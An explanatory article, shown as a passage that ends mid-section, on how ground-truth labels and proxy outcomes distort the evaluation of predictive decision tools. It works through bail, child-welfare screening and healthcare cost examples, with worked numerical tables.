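# Ground-Truth Labels in Algorithmic Decision-Making: Evaluating Predictions When Outcomes Are Measured with Error

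## What a label is and how it can mislead

In machine learning, a ground-truth label is the recorded outcome that developers treat as the correct answer when they train and test a predictive tool. Labels matter most when a prediction informs a decision about a person. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* names several fields where this happens. Doctors choose treatments partly on estimated health risks, banks grant or refuse loans on the estimated chance of default, colleges weigh the chance that an applicant will not finish a degree, and judges consider the chance of reoffending when they detain or release a defendant. In all of these fields, developers train a tool on old records and test it on other old records of the same kind. A fault in the records therefore affects both the tool and its test results, and testing on more of the same records will not reveal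 it.

In medicine, a radiologist may assign a label after reading an image, a laboratory may derive one from a blood test, and an analyst may construct one from a recorded quantity, such as the cost of a patient's care when the question was how much care the patient needed. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations on medical data, lists these sources and warns that labels of every type can be biased. The term "ground truth" makes it easy to forget the work behind a label. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, Florian Jaton, a scholar who worked inside AI teams for 30 months, argues that people build ground-truth datasets deliberately and, in doing so, determine what the algorithm will aim at.

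### From a record to a decision

A predictive decision tool takes recorded facts about a person and returns a risk score, usually an estimate of the probability that some event will happen. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write the facts as X, the score as R and the decision as D. Someone then sets a threshold, and the tool flags everyone who scores above it. Sometimes the threshold reflects only how many people an organisation can help, and sometimes it reflects how many mistaken flags the organisation will accept for each correct one.

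In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The commonly recommended threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries, asked what they would accept, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so the choice is a medical judgement about harms that no statistic computed from the data can settle.

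A flag can trigger the decision automatically. Liu and colleagues observe that in practice, decisions combine the prediction with human judgement, so a judge may release a flagged defendant or detain an unflagged one.

### The usual test

Developers split their labelled records, train the tool on one part and score it on the part they held out. Validation is internal when the test cases come from the same population as the training cases, and external when they come from another place, period or setting. A tool can do well in internal validation and badly in external validation. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many hospitals use. In external validation, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

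We can define the usual measures with an invented group of 1,000 people. The event that the tool should predict happens to 200 of them, and the tool flags 160 of those 200 and 160 of the other 800.

| | Event | No event | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Suppose for now that every label is correct. Sensitivity, which computer scientists often call recall, is the share of true events that the tool flags (160 of 200, or 0.80). The false positive rate is the share of non-events that it flags (160 of 800, or 0.20). Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the event (160 of 320, or 0.50). A judge or doctor deciding about a flagged person needs precision rather than sensitivity, because they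 know the flag but not yet the outcome.

Precision also depends on how common the event is. Suppose the same tool is used in a town where only 100 people in 1,000 have the event, and nothing else changes. It flags 80 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900, so precision falls to 80 in 260, about 0.31. Sensitivity and the false positive rate do not change, because each uses only one column of the table. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) derives this property from the definitions of the two measures.

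Accuracy, the share of people whom the tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The tool classifies 800 of 1,000 people correctly, for an accuracy of 0.80, but a tool that flagged nobody would also score 0.80. Van Calster and colleagues, who reviewed 32 measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2025), advise against relying on accuracy for this and other reasons.

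The remaining two measures concern the scores themselves. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes how well the tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the tool in the table issued only two scores, high for flagged people and low for unflagged people, then of the 160,000 possible pairs, 102,400 would be in the right order, 6,400 in the wrong order and 51,200 tied, so AUC would be 0.80.

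A tool is calibrated if its scores match how often the event occurs, so about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 should have the event. The tool in the table is calibrated if it gives flagged people a score of 0.50 and the rest 0.06, because 160 of 320 and 40 of 680 have the event. If it gave every flagged person 0.90 instead, the other measures would not change, but it would greatly overstate the risk for those 320 people. Real tools can also do well on another measure and still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91 on 894 new patients, but they had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

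All of these figures depend on which column a person belongs in, and in a real test the label alone assigns the column.

### The bail case

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, and in many counties elsewhere, consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. APPR, which provides courts with guides and training for the tool, explains the method in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA uses nine recorded facts about the person's age, current charge, earlier convictions and sentences, and missed court dates. A fixed points system turns these facts into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for violence. Local officials draw up a chart that matches scores to conditions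 of release, and the judge makes the final decision.

The decision, D, is whether to release or detain the person. The target outcome, Y\*, is what the judge cares about, here whether the person would commit a crime if released. Court files record arrests rather than crimes, so a new arrest stands in for the target as the proxy outcome, Y. (Liu and colleagues sometimes write Y for the target and Ỹ for the proxy.) APPR counts any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. Some people commit crimes that the police never trace to them, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing. A missed hearing becomes a label only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so two people who miss the same kind of hearing can get different labels if one court lets it pass.

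The fourth term, Z, is hidden information that the decision-maker used but the data do not record. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists what judges typically have besides the scores, including the strength of the evidence, family ties, work history, housing, and arguments from both lawyers. Liu and colleagues add a judge's impression of the defendant's demeanour. Analysts cannot later adjust for whatever the dataset omits.

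APPR states that researchers built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, immediately validated it on more than 500,000, and found that it predicts its outcomes well across racial and ethnic groups. These results are evidence about arrests and missed hearings among people whom judges released. A larger sample reduces random error but does not narrow the gap between arrest and crime. APPR itself says the outcome is arrest, so the mistake is to read the score as the chance of a new crime.

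### Five sources of trouble

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, arrange X, Z, D, Y\* and Y in a causal diagram, a drawing in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Recorded facts (X) influence decisions (D), so an arrow runs from X to D. Hidden information (Z) influences only the human part of the decision, because the algorithm never receives it. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "measurement model" for the assumptions, often unstated, under which the proxy (Y) can be used in place of the target (Y\*). The lines between the facts and the outcomes have no fixed direction, because poor health, for instance, can lead to a certain medical history or result from it.

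Some tasks also have an arrow from the decision to the outcomes. Release makes a new arrest possible, a treatment may cure a patient, and a loan can default only if a bank grants it. Guerdan and colleagues call such outcomes decision-dependent. An outcome is decision-independent when the decision cannot affect it, as with the nutritional content of a meal or the number of jellybeans in a picture. Measurement error can arise in both kinds of task, but intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding arise only when the decision affects the outcome.

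Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people who make decisions with predictive tools and found that 66 relied on three assumptions: the proxy has no errors, no information is hidden, and the decision does not affect the outcome. The bail case violates all three, so findings from those experiments may not apply in a courtroom.

#### Outcome measurement error

Outcome measurement error is any difference between the proxy and the target, and many writers call it label bias when it is systematic. An employer who trains a tool on managers' reviews to predict job performance has this problem, since a review also reflects the manager. Two label error rates describe the problem. Let a be the chance that someone without the event is labeled as having it, and b the chance that someone with the event is labeled as not having it. Suppose the 1,000 people in the table are defendants on release,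 200 of whom commit a crime. Police arrest 150 of those 200, and also 40 of the 800 who commit none. Then a is 0.05 and b is 0.25. The hidden share h is the number of people who had the event but were not labeled as having it, divided by the total number of people. Here it is 50 in 1,000, or 0.05. The total of 190 arrests is close to the 200 actual offenders, but 90 of the labels are wrong.

The error is differential when its rates differ between groups, or between people the tool flags and people it does not. Heavier policing of one neighbourhood would produce such a difference. A held-out test cannot detect these errors, because the held-out labels contain the same errors. Guerdan and colleagues stress that good results on such a test are not enough to claim valid predictions of the target.

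#### Intervention effects

A decision can change the outcome that is later recorded as the label. Suppose a school tutors the students whom teachers expect to fail, and most of them pass. A tool trained on these records will predict that similar students are likely to pass. If the school then uses the tool to assign tutors, it will pass over students like those whom tutoring helped. The school needs to know how each student would do without a tutor. For a tutored student, this is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under the decision that was not taken, so the school's records don't contain it.

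#### Selective labels

Sometimes the decision determines whether an outcome is recorded. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlender that had repayment data only for the loans its officers had approved. When the software would have refused one of those loans, D'Amour could check its prediction against the borrower's repayment record, but there was no record to check for loans that the software would have approved and an officer had refused. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

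#### Selection bias

Missing outcomes do not always distort a test. If judges released half of the 1,000 people at random, the released group would contain about 100 people with the event and 400 without, the tool would flag about 80 of each, and every measure would stay roughly the same. But judges do not release people at random. Selection bias occurs when recorded or hidden facts influenced past decisions, so that the people with outcomes on file differ from the people without.

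Suppose judges read the same facts as the tool, release all 680 people it would not flag, and release half of the 320 it would flag, chosen at random. Among the released, 120 people have the event and the tool flags 80 of them, so sensitivity appears to be 0.67 when it is 0.80. The false positive rate appears to be 80 in 720, or 0.11, when it is 0.20. Precision is still 0.50, because the judges chose at random whom to release from the flagged group. Selective release can also affect some groups more than others. Guerdan and colleagues point to evidence that models of re-arrest perform worse for groups to whom judges historically denied bail.

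#### Confounding

Confounding occurs when hidden information influences both the decision and the outcome. In this version of the example, the same judges release the same numbers of people, but they choose among the 320 flagged defendants based on what they hear in court. They detain 120 of the 160 who would have offended and 40 of the 160 who would not. Only 40 of the 160 flagged defendants they release go on to offend, so precision appears to be 0.25 when it is 0.50. An analyst with only the file cannot tell whether the flagged group was less dangerous than its scores suggested or the judges were good at picking whom to detain.

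Hidden information does no such damage when the outcome is decision-independent. It can even help in that case, because a person with information the tool lacks can correct its prediction.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines the harmful version in the care of patients after cardiac arrest. Doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded recovery outcome. Those decisions depend on the same judgement of a patient's prospects that the model is supposed to support, and possibly on things staff noticed at the bedside but never wrote down.

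## Choosing the outcome that stands for the target

Before computing any figure, an evaluator should write down the target outcome, list the recorded outcomes that could stand in for it, and test each one. Developers often skip these steps and use whichever label their database already holds. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a tool that predicts something other than what its makers hope to learn. A recommender system predicts clicks, but people can click mindlessly, and its makers want to learn what users prefer. An algorithm that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnosis the radiologist made in the moment, but its makers hope to identify the judgement the radiologist would reach on reflection.

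### Writing down the target

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, takes telephone reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to send an investigator, which the county calls "screening in" the report. Between April 2010 and May 2016, workers screened out 52% of reports. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses the county's records on the people named in the call to compute a score from 1 to 20. Its developers, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, explain how they chose the label in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018).

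A usable statement of a target names the event, the people, the period and the decision that the prediction assumes. Guerdan and colleagues describe the tool's purpose as estimating the risk of maltreatment before the county intervenes. The full target might be the chance that a child suffers severe maltreatment in the next two years if nobody investigates. The tool instead predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years if somebody investigates. Both the event and the assumed decision differ from the target, and neither difference is visible in the score.

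Child welfare agencies keep several records that could serve as the proxy.

| Candidate proxy | Who creates the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New report after the county screens out the first | Anyone who phones again | Many repeat calls do not call for protective services |
| Allegation that an investigation confirms | The agency's own staff | Staff may confirm more cases because the tool flagged them |
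| Removal from home within two years | Staff other than the call workers | A child reaches this stage only after a report and an investigation, and the rates of both may differ by race |
| Hospital visit | Hospital staff | Misses harm that never brings a child to hospital |

Chouldechova and colleagues chose removal from home because it is observable and they consider it a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Call workers do not make that decision, so they cannot bring about the outcome that the tool predicts. The original version also scored the chance of a new report if the worker screened the call out. County leaders never liked that score, and when the county reviewed how it ranked real cases, the score proved a poor guide to which reports deserved an investigation. From the end of 2014, Pennsylvania also required more people to report suspected abuse, so the older records no longer matched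 the current flow of calls.

The choice between these two labels matters. Of the children whom workers screened out, 53% were reported again within two years, while 13% of those screened in were removed from home.

### What a held-out test can check

Guerdan and colleagues divide building a tool into two steps. The developer first adopts a measurement model, Ŷ\* = M(X, D, Y), which turns the information on file into a stand-in for the target. Y can be one proxy or several. The developer then trains a prediction model, Ŷ = P(X), to estimate that stand-in from the facts that will be available when the tool is in use. The measurement model can also draw on facts that developers hold but the tool may not use, such as race where the law forbids its use.

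Some measurement models are elaborate, but the usual one is Ŷ\* = Y, which uses the label unchanged. Developers who never think about measurement use this model by default.

A held-out test compares the predictions (Ŷ) with the stand-in (Ŷ\*). It cannot compare either of them with the target (Y\*), because the records don't contain it. Suppose a tool predicts every arrest correctly among the 1,000 released defendants of the previous section. On held-out records, its sensitivity is 1, its false positive rate is 0 and its precision is 1. Measured against crimes, the tool has a sensitivity of 0.75, because it flags only the 150 of 200 offenders whom the police arrested. Its false positive rate is 0.05, because it also flags the 40 of 800 others whom they arrested. Its precision is 0.79, because only 150 of its 190 flags are right. A better algorithm could not close the gap between the two sets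 of results, because all of it comes from the measurement model.

The Allegheny developers found that their first test had overstated their model's accuracy. They had split the records at random, so siblings from one call could land in both the training and the test data, and they had selected the tool's 71 inputs using all of the records. After they corrected both mistakes, a copy of the original model reached an AUC of 0.74, and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.80. Both figures measure how well the models rank investigated children by their chance of removal from home, not whether removal is a good stand-in for maltreatment.

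Developers sometimes test a measurement model on simulated data, where they know the target's true values because they generated them. Guerdan and colleagues warn that this can lead to overconfidence, because the developers also chose the pattern of errors.

### Reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brings to machine learning the methods social scientists use to measure things that nobody can observe directly. It calls the unobservable idea, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, a construct. It calls the concrete way of measuring a construct, such as using income to measure socioeconomic status, an operationalisation. The paper argues that many of the harms researchers describe as algorithmic unfairness come from a mismatch between the two.

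Construct reliability is the degree to which similar inputs give similar measurements. The most relevant form for decision tools is test–retest reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree if the construct has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rates teachers by their students' test results. A teacher's skill is very unlikely to change that much in a year.

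The UK's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. It added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have caught the problem by starting the window on different days and comparing the results.

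A label can be consistent across repeated measurements and still be a poor measure of the target. A hospital can add up a patient's yearly bills ten times and get the same total, even if that total poorly reflects the patient's health.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement is a meaningful and useful measure of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question for the evaluator | Example |
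|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | A teacher's score that jumps from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Does the operationalisation cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income misses the wealth of an artist who earns little |
| Convergent | Do the measurements agree with established measures of the same construct? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
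| Discriminant | Do they follow some other construct too closely? | A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that the operationalisation leaves out? | Patients with equal predicted costs should be about equally ill |
| Hypothesis | Do they support well-founded claims about the construct? | People of higher status tend to be healthier, but wealthy students with low incomes break the pattern if income is the measure |
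| Consequential | What happens when people act on them? | Universal Credit claimants received less than their entitlement |

A check of predictive validity uses a different outcome from the one in the training data, unlike an ordinary held-out test, which uses the same one.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, would probably agree with other tools that count arrests, and the agreement would hide the weakness they share. Jacobs and Wallach therefore accept such agreement, called convergent evidence, only when the comparison measure has been well validated. They treat validity as a matter of degree that has to be argued for, so an evaluator should not expect a pass-or-fail result.

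*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives a formal test of discriminant validity. The analyst chooses some permissible proxies for the target and one impermissible outcome, which the tool should not predict. In the paper's law-school example, the permissible proxies are first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible outcomes are race and gender. The analyst recalibrates the tool's scores separately for each outcome and computes each person's loss, which is larger the further the prediction is from what happened. With three permissible proxies and one impermissible outcome, each person has four losses, which the analyst ranks from 1 for the best prediction to 4 for the worst. If the tool predicted all four equally well, the impermissible outcome would have an average rank of 2.5. An average well above 2.5 is evidence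 that the tool predicts the permissible proxies better. Any other result is inconclusive, because a small sample can produce it even when the tool does predict the permissible proxies better.

Coston tested a model that predicts above-median first-year grades from admission test scores and college grades. It passed for gender but not for race. Its scores correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with the first-year grades it was built to predict (0.22). A version trained to conceal race lowered the correlation with race to 0.10 but also failed.

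The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data are white. After recalibration, a score with no information about race would give everyone a 0.93 probability of being white and have a log loss of about 0.25. A score with no information about an outcome split at the median would have a log loss of about 0.69. Recalibration does not remove this difference, so an analyst who uses the test should check how common each outcome is before interpreting a failure.

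### The oracle test

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which an oracle perfectly predicts, for every individual, whether the recorded event will happen. They then ask which concerns about the tool would remain. Any concern that disappears was about the prediction model. The remaining concerns are about the choice of label or the way people use the score.

Researchers found four remaining concerns about the Allegheny tool. One is that removal from home may be a better proxy for severe maltreatment in some groups than in others, because reporting, screening and investigation may differ by race. They consider this a greater danger in criminal justice, where arrest is the proxy for offending.

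Another problem is that the score covers only part of what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose from a decision. Economists call the parts left out omitted payoffs. The county may want to investigate a family that needs help even if the child is unlikely to be removed, but a test against the removal label counts that investigation as a false positive. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of judges' bail decisions by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, similarly argues that an algorithm's value cannot be worked out until someone has specified which payoffs to include.

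Suppose a judge cares about missed hearings and violent crime, and considers one violent crime ten times as bad as one missed hearing. Defendant A has a 40% chance of missing a hearing and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime. Defendant B's chances are 10% and 15%. The expected harm is 0.4 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.5 for A and 0.1 + 10 × 0.15 = 1.6 for B. But a tool that perfectly estimates the chance of a missed hearing will rate A as four times as risky as B. Correcting label errors would not help, because the label has none. The judge needs a second prediction, for violent crime, or a label that combines the two events with weights the judge accepts.

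An oracle can still predict that a child will be removed from home without giving a reason. Its prediction also does not show whether a particular service would prevent the removal, because that depends on counterfactual outcomes.

The test takes little time or money, but its results depend on who takes part. A statistician may not know what call workers listen for. The tool does not use the allegation itself, so it can miss an acute incident that a caller describes. Supervisors overrode the tool in nearly one in four of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation, and the developers found those decisions hard to explain. The supervisors may have had information from the call, or they may have cared about something other than removal from home. A panel that included supervisors could have told the developers which. The test also doesn't show how large each problem is. To estimate that,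 an evaluator needs data on more than one outcome.

### Scoring one tool on several outcomes

Outcome cross-validation can provide such evidence when several proxies have been recorded. A developer trains a model on one proxy and scores it against others that experts consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues regard strong results across all of them as evidence that the training label is a suitable stand-in for the target. The developer can repeat this with each proxy as the training label and put the results in a table, with training labels in the rows and scoring outcomes in the columns.

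The best outcomes for evaluating a model come from people or institutions that had no part in creating the training label. In child welfare, hospital records meet this condition. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) describes an earlier study that compared risk scores with later hospital and emergency visits, and notes that few studies have tested the validity of child welfare risk models. It also warns that interventions can distort the comparison. An agency is likely to step in with a family it considers high-risk, and if that prevents injuries, the score could look less valid than it is.

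Agreement between proxies can also be misleading because, as Jacobs and Wallach explain, two proxies can agree while missing the same people. An influential study of label choice shows that even proxies that predict one another well can select very different people.

### Medical cost as a label for medical need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so they use commercial algorithms to find the patients who should benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such product at a large academic hospital. The industry estimates that such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the US each year.

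The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores, training objective and the patients' later outcomes, which outsiders seldom see together. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the next year's total medical spending. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The system asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

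Obermeyer and colleagues first compared illness in Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg, which is associated in trial data with a 7.6% difference in mortality.

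They then compared spending at equal scores and found little difference. At the median score, spending in the following year was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059. By the usual standard, the tool was well calibrated for both groups.

Both findings can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. All of the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, such as transport, competing demands from work and child care, and distrust of the health system. If each chronic condition added $2,000 a year to a White patient's costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's, a prediction of $8,000 would be exactly right for a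 White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. A tool that predicted cost more accurately would therefore reproduce this difference in illness more closely.

The researchers simulated a version of the programme without the health gap. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the disparity but does not forecast what a new label would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that the patients actually had, which a tool would have to predict in advance.

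The researchers next trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. They evaluated each model on all three outcomes. The first three columns of figures below give the share of each outcome found among the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

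| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but never by more than 4.4 percentage points. Yet the choice of label nearly doubles the Black share of the group with the highest scores, as the last column shows. An evaluator who looked only at overall performance could miss this and choose the label that was easiest to obtain. Outcome cross-validation therefore also needs a breakdown by group and a look at who is selected.

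Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its national data, which covered 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

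Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, but it does not establish that the new label is correct. A chronic condition appears in the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, so a patient who seldom sees a doctor can look healthy on the new label too. The programme could also have altered the outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect on health, and researchers have since re-analysed the cost label by enrolment status.

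### Later work on labels in health tools

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same three labels with a method for detecting a bad label from a small sample. Their measure, AEquity, estimates how many patients from a group a model needs to learn that group's records well. If the estimates for Black and White patients in the high-risk category differ, the label is probably selecting different kinds of patients from the two groups. Using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, they found a gap of 0.47 when total cost defined high risk. AEquity uses a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. With active chronic conditions as the label, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

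A developer could run this check before training a model. But it shows only that the selected patients resemble each other, and a label could select similar patients from both groups and still miss those in greatest need.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people with disease-range blood results have no record of the disease. It uses data from UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. Ordinary medical records contain a blood result only if somebody ordered the test. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with results in the diabetes range had no diagnosis or treatment on file. The share was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. Within five years, 81% of the unrecorded diabetes group had a diagnosis or a relevant prescription, compared with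 only 31% of the unrecorded anaemia group.

Missing diagnoses were spread unevenly across groups, but not in the way the cost study might suggest. Doctors recorded anaemia sooner in non-white participants and in the most deprived fifth of participants, even after the researchers allowed for severity. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a faulty health label always understates the needs of the disadvantaged group, and they need to measure the direction of the error for each label.

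Jeong and colleagues also measured how the choice of label affects a tool that helps doctors choose which undiagnosed people to test. They trained models on identical inputs but different labels, then counted how many people with disease-range blood results each model placed in its highest-scoring 10%. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer of these people than models trained on the blood results.

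Testing the models against later diagnoses, a common substitute when blood results are missing, did not solve the problem. Among the anaemia models that used the same learning method, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at ranking people by whether their blood was in the anaemia range at enrolment. This may be because a later diagnosis can be the late discovery of an existing condition. Of the participants whose first diabetes record came in the year after enrolment, 48% were already in the diabetes range on the day of the blood test.

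The blood result is also a proxy. A diagnosis needs confirmation and a clinician's judgement, and one abnormal value may not last. When the project retested participants who still had no recorded diagnosis, only 26% of the anaemia group were still in the disease range. The figure for diabetes was 43%, based on only 23 people. A doctor would probably have been right not to diagnose some of the cases that the diagnosis-trained models missed.

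### When every candidate is poor

If no single proxy on the list is trustworthy, an evaluator can combine several into an index, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health and cost. An index helps when the errors in its parts have different causes. If every part depends on the same contact with doctors or police, combining them doesn't remove the resulting error.

A more modest response is to keep the best candidate outcome and describe it accurately. The Allegheny score estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, given an investigation, and the county can describe it in those words. In training, the county told staff that the score is not evidence about whether the current allegation is true. The county also withholds the score from the workers who investigate, so that the score does not influence their findings.

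If several labels are equally defensible, the evaluator can report results under all of them. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) studies how reasonable design choices can give the same person different risk scores. In a 2018 Iowa case, State v. Gordon, one tool classified the defendant as high-risk for sexual reoffending and another classified him as average. Greene and colleagues propose that developers document the reasonable alternatives and compute each person's score under every one. Suppose two models trained on different labels each flag 320 of 1,000 people, and both flag the same 200. Then 440 people have at least one flag, and for 240 of them the flag depends on which label the developer chose. A judge or doctor handling one of those 240 cases has good reason to give the score less weight.

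Coston's advice for a tool that fails the discriminant-validity test applies to weak labels more generally. The analyst should first collect more data, because the failure may be due only to a small sample. If the tool still fails, the analyst should re-examine what it is supposed to predict and perhaps switch to another proxy. Coston warns against altering labels, inputs and models until one combination passes, since enough attempts will produce a pass by chance. An analyst who intends to compare several models should list them all beforehand and correct the significance threshold for the number of tests. Sometimes the analyst should conclude that the decision is not suited to prediction.

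The people who make the decision today also work from imperfect evidence, so a weak label does not by itself show that a tool makes matters worse. In a paper accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and co-authors found that introducing the Allegheny tool reduced racial disparities in screening decisions and in removals from home. This is evidence about how decisions changed once workers had the score, but it does not establish whether removal from home is a good measure of maltreatment. To settle that question, a county would need records of harm that do not depend on its own staff.

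## What label errors do to accuracy, fairness and the choice of model

Every label in the previous section contained errors, but an evaluator usually has to use one of them. How much the errors distort the evaluation depends more on which cases are mislabeled than on how many. A label that misses 30% of events can still leave a tool's measured sensitivity correct, while one that misses only 20% can overstate it by ten percentage points.

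### The 1,000 people again, with faulty labels

Of the 1,000 defendants on release, 200 commit a crime. The tool flags 160 of the 200 offenders and 160 of the other 800 defendants, so its true sensitivity is 0.80, its false positive rate is 0.20 and its precision is 0.50. Suppose the police never arrest an innocent person (a = 0) but miss 30% of both flagged and unflagged offenders (b = 0.30). They arrest 112 of the 160 flagged offenders and 28 of the 40 unflagged ones. The arrest data wrongly count the other 60 offenders as non-offenders.

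| | Arrest on record | No arrest on record | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 112 | 208 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 652 | 680 |
| All | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Measured sensitivity is 112 in 140, still 0.80, because the arrested offenders are a random sample of all offenders. The false positive rate rises to 208 in 860, or 0.24, because the 48 flagged offenders who were not arrested now count as false positives. Precision falls to 112 in 320, or 0.35. A judge who trusted that figure would think about two in three flagged defendants will commit no crime, when the true share is half.

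*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives these effects in general form. It covers records that confirm some events and leave all other cases unlabelled. In molecular biology, an experiment can show that a protein has a certain function, but a failed experiment does not show that it lacks one. The measured false positive rate is then a weighted average of the tool's flag rates among hidden events and among real non-events. In the table, hidden events make up 7% of the 860 people with no arrest, so the measured rate is 0.07 × 0.80 + 0.93 × 0.20 ≈ 0.24.

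Now suppose that a flag brings closer supervision, so the police record the crimes of 90% of flagged offenders and only 40% of the others. They arrest 144 of the 160 flagged offenders and 16 of the 40 unflagged ones. Measured sensitivity is 144 in 160, or 0.90, because the tool failed to flag 40 offenders but only 16 of them appear in the records. The false positive rate rises slightly to 0.21, and precision falls slightly to 0.45. An evaluator would conclude that the tool flags 90% of offenders, because the flag helped to create the labels used to test it.

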